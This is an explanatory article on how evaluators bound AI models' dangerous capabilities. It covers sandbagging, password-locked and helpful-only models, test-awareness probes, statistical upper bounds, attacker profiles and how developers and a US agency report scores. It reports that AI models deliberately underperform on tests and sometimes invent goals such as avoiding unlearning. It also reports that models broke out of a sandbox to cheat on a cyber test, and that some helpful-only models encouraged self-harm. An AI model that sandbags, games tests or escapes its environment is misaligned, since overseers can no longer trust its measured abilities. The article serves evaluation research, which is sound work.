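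The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no sandbagging model scored higher, and most scored lower. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had some success with this method, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data closer to the test questions.

They recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tested task whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible for a dangerous capability evaluation because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. Elicitation only has to raise the score, while detecting sandbagging also requires ruling out innocent reasons for the improvement. However, two sandbagging models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, are too few to estimate how often this training would fail.

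### How realistic is planted concealment?

Ordinary training can also hide abilities, as the base Olmo model's mathematics scores showed. Such cases are useful but rare, and no password reveals the full extent of a naturally hidden skill. Researchers can measure that extent when they deliberately lock a skill behind a password, but these locks may differ from natural concealment in ways that affect the results.

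Greenblatt and colleagues give three possible differences between planted and naturally hidden skills, the first two of which would make planted skills easier to recover. First, their models had been trained on the strong answers shortly before or during locking, so those answers may have been unusually easy to bring back. Second, the weak answers imitated strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. Third, a password is a simple switch, whereas a naturally hidden skill may depend on context in more complicated ways.

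One objection is that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which more fine-tuning can easily undo. Greenblatt's team tested this with very small models that applied chains of simple functions to numbers. Models trained from scratch to be locked needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Unlocking the models trained from scratch still took fairly few examples, which partly answers the objection, but the task was far simpler than writing code or planning an experiment.

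It is unclear whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to detect than sandbagging trained into a model. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, so the models didn't need to work out in writing when or how to do it. A model without such training might have to reason about it, and a monitor could read that reasoning. But such a model might also adapt to the evaluator's methods, which a password-locked model doesn't do. When Jang and colleagues gave current frontier models enough information about their training, some reasoned about holding back during it. These models were more limited in their tendency to act on such plans than in their ability to devise them.

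In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that if a few prompts can unlock a model's hidden skill, their success is better evidence of a weak lock than of a good elicitation method. If locking has destroyed the skill, a method's failure to find it is no evidence against the method. They therefore want test models that resist elicitation, keep the skill and underperform only on selected tasks.

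To build one, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to report software flaws that a weaker supervising model could also find, and to withhold harder ones. They checked that its private reasoning still identified the withheld flaws. The model resisted ten rounds of prompting and some fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, but it only partly resisted training. The task also differs from a dangerous capability evaluation, since the model was withholding help with defence. Even so, the result shows that success on an ordinary password-locked model can make a method look better than it is, which is one reason a failed search doesn't by itself put an upper bound on a model's capability.

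### Side effects of helpful-only training

A helpful-only model may still underperform, since the audit's anti-refusal training removed refusals but not sandbagging. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o trained without examples of safety-related queries and refusals, then rewarded for answering every query. The model scored 7% on a test of misaligned behaviour because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas; for example, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user.

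In 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme supported by Anthropic examined such side effects more broadly in helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in two Qwen models altered to comply. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some requests, and after complying with others it often expressed regret if the user asked about the answer. That regret could disrupt a test that needs cooperation over many turns. Most of the models also agreed with users who described delusions.

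The most worrying result for capability testing came from an arithmetic test. The system prompt gave the model a goal, and other information suggested that scoring well would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the normal version. The normal version often recognised the situation as an evaluation and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version's reasoning put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

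The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their normal counterparts or less, so helpful-only training doesn't always increase sandbagging. The test used easy sums, and nobody has shown that helpful-only Opus 4.5 would also sandbag on biology questions. But agent scaffolds often give the model a goal, and an evaluator would need to make sure that nothing in the prompt makes a high score seem to conflict with that goal.

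To find out what causes the side effects, the fellows trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of harmful compliance, adding mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same side effects appeared, including some misaligned answers. When the fellows replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no severe misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the misalignment.

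As a remedy, the researchers wrote a constitution, a document that describes how a helpful-only model should behave. One version of the training added questions and answers about the constitution, and another also added synthetic documents based on it. Both versions kept compliance high, and the resulting models gave fewer misaligned answers, expressed less regret and were better at following a system prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests.

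The remedy didn't stop the models from validating delusions. The version with synthetic documents had the most consistent helpful-only character, but it also sandbagged more than the normal models and the other helpful-only ones, which could lower its capability scores. It occasionally sandbagged even when the prompt gave it no goal, and its reasoning included a made-up one, such as getting deployed or avoiding unlearning.

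An evaluator can run the helpful-only and released versions of a model on harmless tasks about as hard as those in the dangerous capability test, using the same system prompt. If the helpful-only version does much worse, its score on the dangerous capability test probably understates what the underlying model can do.

### When a model recognises a test

The normal version of Opus 4.5 did better on the arithmetic test partly because it recognised the test. When a test uses harmful requests, recognising it can lower the model's score because the model refuses more often. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that the effect depends on what the model's reasoning suggests the user is testing.

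They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they most often led the model to mention a test. The requests didn't indicate whether they were testing capability or safety. A grader model sorted the runs by what Qwen wrote in its reasoning. The "capability" category includes remarks that the user may be testing whether the model can follow instructions, and "safety" covers remarks that the user may be testing whether it will refuse.

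| What the reasoning said about a test | Runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Capability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

With each request weighted equally, the model complied 57% of the time when it mentioned a capability test and 25% when it mentioned a safety test. It refused more often in both cases than when it mentioned no test. This doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the refusals, because a request that looks especially harmful could prompt both the recognition and the refusal.

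To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about a test into the reasoning of runs that hadn't mentioned one. In their main comparison, the refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points lower when the sentence described a capability test than when it described a safety test. One passage in the paper reports the opposite, but this appears to be a mistake, because the refusal-rate comparisons and the discussion both support a lower rate for capability tests. A repeat with OLMo-3-32B showed a similar pattern.

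So the refusal rate in a dangerous capability evaluation depends partly on how much the questions look like a test. If the prompts suggest a safety test and real users' requests don't, the evaluation may overstate how often the model refuses in practice. The effect could be smaller on typical prompts, since the researchers chose prompts that made Qwen unusually likely to mention testing.

Some evaluators try to suppress test awareness by adjusting the model's hidden states. When Zhuang and Aranguri did this, both the number and the mix of the model's remarks about being tested changed. Among runs that mentioned a test, the share that mentioned only safety fell from 44% to 38%, while the share that didn't specify the kind of test rose from 19% to 42%. Evaluators therefore can't use the percentage reduction in test awareness to predict how refusals will change.

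### Test awareness or just benchmark format?

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also train probes to detect test awareness in its hidden states. They usually train a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, and a probe could learn to detect that instead.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it was a test by rewriting ordinary requests in benchmark format and using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as test items in a conversational format. The table shows how often two kinds of probe classified each type of prompt as a test. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four types of prompt.

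| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary request in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test item | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary request | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe was detecting format. It classified nearly all reformatted requests as tests and missed every conversational test item. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and ordinary requests used in training. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

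The paired probe did much better, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to tell apart the particular dialogue collections used for the two conversational sets. An opening line from a dialogue benchmark doesn't necessarily look like a test to a model, even if researchers later use it as one. Testing the probe on new sources of both kinds of conversation would help show which explanation is right.

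The study used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't show that larger models lack test awareness. Neither probe classified any prompts from HarmBench or another safety benchmark as tests. An evaluator who relied on either probe might conclude that a model was unaware it was in a safety test, when the probe may be unable to detect that kind of awareness.

An evaluator who rewrites a hazard test to look like ordinary use can face the same confusion. If the score rises, it could be because the model is less aware of being tested or because the format changed. The evaluator can separate these causes with the two-by-two design used to compare base and tuned models, giving each question in both formats, with and without signs that it belongs to a test.

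## Which tests give a conservative upper bound?

If a model completes a dangerous task, it can do that task, whatever happens on later attempts. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that version of the model. Leaving aside luck, each test therefore gives a lower bound on ability, and several tests together give the highest of their scores:

ability ≥ max(score in set-up 1, score in set-up 2, …)

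Trying more set-ups can raise the lower bound, but it can't turn it into an upper bound. An upper bound also requires an argument that nobody in the stated setting would elicit more capability from the model than the evaluator did.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the evidence from finding a harmful output with the evidence from not finding one. If a test wrongly reports a harmful output 1% of the time, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 100. If the output is rare, a test is almost as likely to find nothing in a capable model as in an incapable one, so finding nothing hardly changes the odds.

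A pass also has to come from solving the task. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. A pass like this doesn't show that a model could solve the exercises, although the break-in is evidence of serious ability.

### What an upper bound has to assume

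*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Evaluators can't stage a real attack, so they test the model on a substitute task, bring out its best performance and extrapolate to the real risk.

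Redwood separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get from the model by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that the test didn't. Generalization-bounding elicitation has to catch cases like Oak, an audited model that showed its hacking skill only when a list was indented by two spaces.

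Human-bounding elicitation requires the evaluators to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably have more skill. But evaluators usually have only weeks to work with a model, while users of a popular model have months or years. An advantage that most users lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, helps make up for the shorter time.

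The bound also holds only while conditions stay the same. No red team can match the whole research community, which will keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to the results.

Generalization-bounding elicitation needs different premises depending on the method. An evaluator who prompts a helpful-only model has to list the ways it might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or imitating what a human would say instead of finding the best answer. The evaluator then argues that helpful-only training has removed most of these and that the rest are unlikely. That argument is plausible for reluctance to cause harm, which would show up across many training tasks, but less so for sandbagging, which a model could limit to a few important tests.

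When Redwood published the argument, its author thought models weren't yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. That premise is now weaker, since Jang and colleagues found that some frontier models reason about holding back when they know enough about their training. Redwood suggests checking whether a model scores below the trend from earlier models, or fails easy questions while passing hard ones. Either pattern would be suspicious, but many capabilities improve too unevenly for a normal-looking result to rule out sandbagging.

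Task-specific fine-tuning can remove sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, gets less reward for it, and stops as a result of the training. If there are only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, the training set may not include an example that corrects a model that sandbags on one of the test tasks.

Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to a model's best work. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to copy the humans could make them worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't require copying humans, but it works only if the model tries good strategies. If it still reveals no dangerous ability, the case for safety is stronger, provided the model wasn't resisting the training.

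Experiments with planted skills, such as *The Elicitation Game*, test whether training removes underperformance. But researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen, so they can't test whether a method recovers a skill that nobody has ever elicited.

### What each test can miss or inflate

The table compares the main options and matches them to the two threat settings: misuse through a company's service and misuse by someone who has the weights.

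| Test | What it can miss | What can inflate the score | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model in its chat format | Knowledge behind refusals; gains from retraining | A judge that counts useless answers as harmful | Service setting, with safeguards on and repeated attempts |
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model can write an answer or carry out a plan | Guesses and clues in the options | A first check of knowledge in either setting |
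| Best of several formats | Skills that need tools or training | Luck in choosing the format | Finding a good prompt for either setting |
| Base model | Skills added by later training, including tool use | Guesses and clues on multiple-choice tests | Weights setting, if the base weights are available |
| Helpful-only model with tools | Remaining refusals, sandbagging, gains from subject training | Strategies or materials that the expected user wouldn't have | Service setting if refusals fail; starting point for the weights setting |
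| Task-specific fine-tuning | Skills the training data doesn't reach; resistance to training | Learning the test or acquiring a new skill | Weights setting |

In the service setting, testing the released model shows what a user gets while the safeguards work, and testing a helpful-only model with the same tools estimates what the user could get if the safeguards failed. A developer needs both results because, if a model scores low only because it refuses, its safety depends entirely on those refusals.

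When people have access to a model's weights, Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at most make this sufficiently difficult. The most cautious practical test therefore starts with a helpful-only model, adds tools and then trains it on the subject being tested, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The evaluator should keep the best score from all the tests, because fine-tuning can damage a model and a helpful-only version can do worse than the released one. If an attacker could provide the same training, a skill learned during fine-tuning belongs in the estimate for the setting where attackers have the weights, though it is weak evidence that the released model already had that skill.

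Multiple-choice tests are the easiest way to check whether a model lacks knowledge, because guesses and clues usually raise the score. If several versions of a model score near chance in several formats, the simplest explanation is that they lack the knowledge being tested.

### Choosing the best of ten formats

Suppose a model would score 50% in the long run in each of ten formats, and the evaluator tries all ten on 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is:

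√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Some formats will give scores above 50% and some below. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten scores will average about 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points, above the true score. The evaluator would then report about 57.7% for a model whose true score is 50%.

The errors usually aren't independent, because every format uses the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together. When the correlation between the errors of any two formats is ρ, the average excess becomes:

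1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls from 7.7 points to about 3.8. Choosing the format on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this bias, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

Real prompt searches show a smaller effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to find prompts for 11 open models, then tested the models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and method. The reference was a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so some of that difference may be because the winner really was better than most of them. The excess was only 0.7 to 0.9 points when compared with a procedure that repeatedly chose a winner on half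 of the questions and scored it on the other half.

An apparent improvement can be smaller than chance would produce. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with an original prompt, measuring accuracy on whichever group of comments the model classified least accurately. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, but Marchenko and Somov calculated that chance alone would give the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7 points.

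To find that figure, they resampled the test questions 4,000 times, shifted each prompt's gains so that they averaged zero, and recorded the largest gain in each sample. This preserves the correlation between prompts, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess it. By this method, the best prompt on another task, detecting contradictions between sentences, did beat chance. But when Marchenko and Somov tested four prompts on two other models after those prompts had significantly helped the worst group on one model, none of the gains held.

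An inflated score is a poor upper bound because the inflation depends on how many formats the evaluator tried and how few questions there were, not on how dangerous the model is. A team that tries 50 formats would report a higher score than a team that tries five, even if the formats are equally good. It is better to get an unbiased score from fresh questions and then add a deliberate margin.

### Counting a question if any format gets it right

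Some evaluators may be tempted to count a question as solved if the model gets it right in any format. On a four-option test, a blind guess is wrong 75% of the time. With five formats and independent guesses, the chance of at least one right answer is:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

A model that guesses every answer would therefore score about 76%, while one that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest would score about 88%, so the test barely distinguishes between them. In practice, guesses may not be fully independent across formats. If the model always guessed B, its score from guessing would stay near 25% however many formats were tried.

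One alternative is to count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in at least three of the five formats, which lowers the score from independent guessing to about 10%. This could miss knowledge that only one format brings out, so it is also worth reporting the score for each format.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is fair when an attacker could tell which attempt had worked. In a hacking exercise, finding the hidden string confirms success, so someone who can make five attempts benefits from the best of them. Someone who gets five different answers to a multiple-choice biology question still has to know which is right. Counting the best attempt at a laboratory protocol likewise assumes that the user can recognise it.

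### No successes in 100 attempts

If a model never succeeds in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be above zero. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate *p* at which 100 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3%. For other large samples with no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the limit. An evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success to bring it below 1%. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

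A model with a success rate at the 3% limit would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. The test therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can try as often as the evaluator did and recognise a success.

The upper bound also applies only to that set-up and that kind of task. When a faulty token limit made every request to GPT-5.4 fail, running more questions would have made the result look more certain but no more accurate. A hundred attempts at one task also show little about other tasks in the same field.

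In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a statistical test against a chosen safety threshold. Their sequential version checks results as they arrive and can need up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They also correct for testing many capabilities at once, because each additional test is another chance to clear a dangerous capability by luck. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited findings of no capability rested on too few attempts to support the thresholds in the accompanying policy claims.

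In February 2026, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (James Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Kaur agrees about rare harms but thinks tests that find no harm are quite informative about common ones. Getting no harmful output from 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

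Krueger is closer to the truth for dangerous capabilities, because the main doubt is often about the method, and repeating the method doesn't resolve it. A better method can provide far more evidence than a bigger benchmark. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once on a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence if dangerous models produced harm 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. But the calculation requires knowing how often the procedure works on dangerous models, and experiments with planted skills give only a rough idea of that.

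### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the risk?

A test by experts with a large budget may be a poor guide to what an amateur could do. CSIS compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Some are in place before the AI adds any, and others, such as laboratory materials, may still be missing afterwards. A developer that treats the expert result as a forecast of ordinary misuse may withhold a useful model or block legitimate research for little gain in safety.

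*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that using 95% upper limits to be conservative can backfire. For instance, a model with no successes in 100 attempts has an upper limit of 3%, while one with a single success in 1,000 has a limit of about 0.5%. The first model looks six times as dangerous mainly because it was tested less. A decision-maker needs the best estimate and the amount of evidence as well as the limit.

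There are good reasons to specify whose performance the bound covers, but they don't justify weak elicitation. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to malicious actors with different levels of AI skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. An evaluator can then report one bound for an untrained user with a chatbot and another for a funded team with access to the model's weights.

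James Zhang proposes describing each actor by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two actors who both seem "moderately capable" may need different tests. One of Zhang's examples is a graduate researcher in microbiology with months to spare but little money. This person needs more help with planning than with basic facts, so a test might use trained biologists and long planning tasks. Another example is a small criminal group with some money and AI skill but little time and little knowledge of its target. A test for that group might measure how quickly the model fills those gaps.

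The evaluator can use the profile to choose how to elicit the model's capabilities. Ordinary prompting may be enough to represent a beginner, while an expert might use fine-tuning and a purpose-built scaffold. The actor's money and time help determine whether to count success in five attempts or in 100. They also set the limit on how much text the model may process. The AI Security Institute found that larger limits went with higher success rates on cyber tasks. If the actor already knows how to do one step, the evaluator can supply it so that the model's failure there doesn't end the test.

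*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses this approach. Its participants, who weren't experts in the field, wrote plans from the point of view of a fictional attacker described in a one-page profile. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios allowed $7,500 in total resources, and the nuclear scenario allowed $75,000.

Tests for low-budget actors should include fine-tuning. Removing Kimi K2.5's refusals cost less than $500 in computing, and once someone has published a modified model, everyone else can download it without paying for the training. Past spending suggests that large-scale malicious fine-tuning is far beyond such actors' budgets. James Zhang puts its cost at $1 million to $10 million and cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than the equivalent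 of $50,000 today.

At the other extreme, evaluators may be unable to elicit a model's capabilities as well as a government could. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that information about states' real capabilities is classified. It also argues that a state has little reason to spend heavily on eliciting a model that can't do more than the state's own experts. This argument weakens as models overtake experts on some technical tests, and it doesn't apply if a model saves the state a great deal of work.

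The evaluator should write down the attacker profile before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer with a worrying score could switch to a weaker attacker and declare the model safe.

### Safety margins and retesting

A safety margin is the gap that an evaluator leaves between a measured score and the level that would require stronger safeguards. It has to cover chance errors, ability that the evaluator failed to bring out, and improvements in methods before the next test. A simple version adds them:

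cautious estimate = upper confidence limit + allowance for missed ability + allowance for later improvements

Suppose a model scores 40% on 400 fresh questions. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 44%. If the evaluator adds 8 points for missed ability and 5 for later improvements, the cautious estimate is 57%, just below a threshold of 60%. If the allowance for missed ability is 28 points instead, the estimate is 77%. Statistical error is the easiest part to calculate, but it adds only about 4 points here, less than either allowance.

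An older experiment shows how evaluators might choose the allowance. METR (2024), an independent evaluation organisation, tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The success rate was 5% with the base model and 30% after OpenAI's later training. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

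METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to improve a model greatly once its developer had trained it well for agent tasks. But newer models show larger gaps between set-ups on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3, which is a reason not to use 8 points as a general allowance. An allowance needs to come from similar tasks and a similar model, and even then a new method could exceed it.

Under METR's example protocol, elicitation isn't good enough if another team could quickly and predictably improve the score on the test tasks. The protocol also says that an evaluator who needs 95% confidence should repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, correcting for the choice of when to stop, or else treat the model as above the threshold.

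The margin has to cover more than random error. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU code requires companies to account for gaps and limitations in their evaluations when they set it. A company that tested only simple prompts should therefore set a wider margin than one that also tried tools and fine-tuning.

No margin lasts indefinitely. The European Commission's chapter calls for lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, user access, the compute used to answer each request, or the model's tools and permissions. A new scaffold can justify retesting even if the model's weights haven't changed. The AI Security Institute also thinks that elicitation experiments could help forecast later capabilities, since capabilities that require a specialist's scaffold today may become ordinary features.

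Retesting protects the public only if someone can act on the result. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw access to it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do either, so the margin at release has to cover years of improvements by other people. One forum comment suggests predicting what a motivated actor could do with $1 million of further work four years later, and basing the release decision on the upper end of a 95% range. This would require much better forecasts of elicitation than researchers have now. Without such forecasts, a developer could first offer the model only as a service and use retests to see how quickly outside methods improve its score.

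## What do developers and public bodies test and report?

Outsiders learn how a company tested a new model mainly from the model's system card, a document about its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. To judge a dangerous capability score, a reader needs to know which version of the model produced it and what the testers did to bring out the model's best performance. Even the version can be hard to identify, because a company may release one model under two names.

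### Which version earned the score?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic began this arrangement in June 2026, when it offered Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners.

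Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports benchmark scores for Fable with the safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. These scores are useful to customers who want to know what the product will do, but less useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because refusals can lower them, as they did for the earlier Fable 5 in biomedical exams.

Mythos gets closer to the model's full ability, but it still has some safeguards, so it isn't helpful-only. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were more cautious because they included several helpful-only checkpoints. Testing several makes it less likely that one badly trained checkpoint will determine the estimate.

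xAI took a simpler approach with an older model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company explains that it ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint". This is a good guide to the released model if little training followed. But xAI had also trained the model to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, so a low score on an open-ended hazard test of that checkpoint could reflect refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use separately from dual-use capabilities, which helps to keep willingness apart from ability. Grok 4.20 can also run as a single agent or as several working together, so readers need to know which mode produced a score.

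Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds as the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations", so a score lowered by a filter would be the wrong one to compare with them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the company publishes full results in reports like this one and only summarises them in its model cards.

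In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach this level. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

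According to the announcement, Astra can do this "with the right tools and access". This qualification matters little for a positive finding, but if OpenAI had placed Astra below the threshold, its argument would have depended heavily on the choice of tools.

The table brings these cases together, along with OpenAI's earlier study of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

| Developer and model | Version or conditions | What the result can describe |
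|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Several helpful-only and safety-tuned snapshots, plus the release candidate | Ability with and without most refusals |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Public version with safeguards on | What an ordinary user gets |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same model with more permissive safeguards | What an approved organisation gets |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Right tools and access", with nobody guiding each step | Ability to attack well-defended systems |
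| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Released version and versions retrained as an attacker might | What one well-funded attempt could achieve with the weights |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Near-final release checkpoint | Roughly what the released model does |

### A biology trial with people

Some developers also test what people can achieve with a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial with two scenarios, one about rare-earth elements and one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5.

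Those figures suggest that Mythos saved a lot of time, but they are estimates and opinions, and no submitted plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic reports that the model was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The teams also ran into "significant operational issues", which confound the results and which Anthropic attributes at least partly to the product and its tools. A well-funded attacker might build better tools, so a cautious estimate would require either repeating the test with the problems fixed or using a wider safety margin.

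### How a public body tested GLM-5.2

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its set-up in unusual detail. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model and ran them on its own servers, so no hosting company could change the template or settings. It used a compressed, 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt, output length, randomness and reasoning. CAISI checked for mistakes by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark.

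Matching a known score is good evidence that the template works. But both benchmarks use only questions and answers, so they could miss a fault in tool calls like the one vLLM found with Kimi K2. Adding a short tool-using task would cover that gap.

The prompt can still matter for a strong model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% with the prompt on one of the tests, where the four comparison models scored between 97.1% and 100%. Leaving out the prompt would probably have moved GLM-5.2 from the middle of the group to last place.

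For tasks that required tools, CAISI used ReAct, the single-loop scaffold that did worse than a planning scaffold for several models in Starace's tests. It limited each attempt on its hacking exercises to a million weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 1 million unique input tokens and processes 20 million input tokens in total uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens. It would have to stop soon afterwards, but an attacker with more money could let it continue.

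CAISI says that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and that the likely reasons are its system prompt, scaffold and token limit. The hacking exercises used the same kind of scaffold, so those scores may also be too low.

The two main cyber tests were ExploitBench, in which a model must build an attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a set of difficult capture-the-flag exercises. The scores in the table are percentages.

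| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 came last of the four on both tests, but the leader changed from one to the other. CAISI combined results from these and older cyber tests into one estimate of each model's ability, using a method from school testing called item response theory. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

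*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance of success on a task would have a 91% chance if its ability rose by 400 points.

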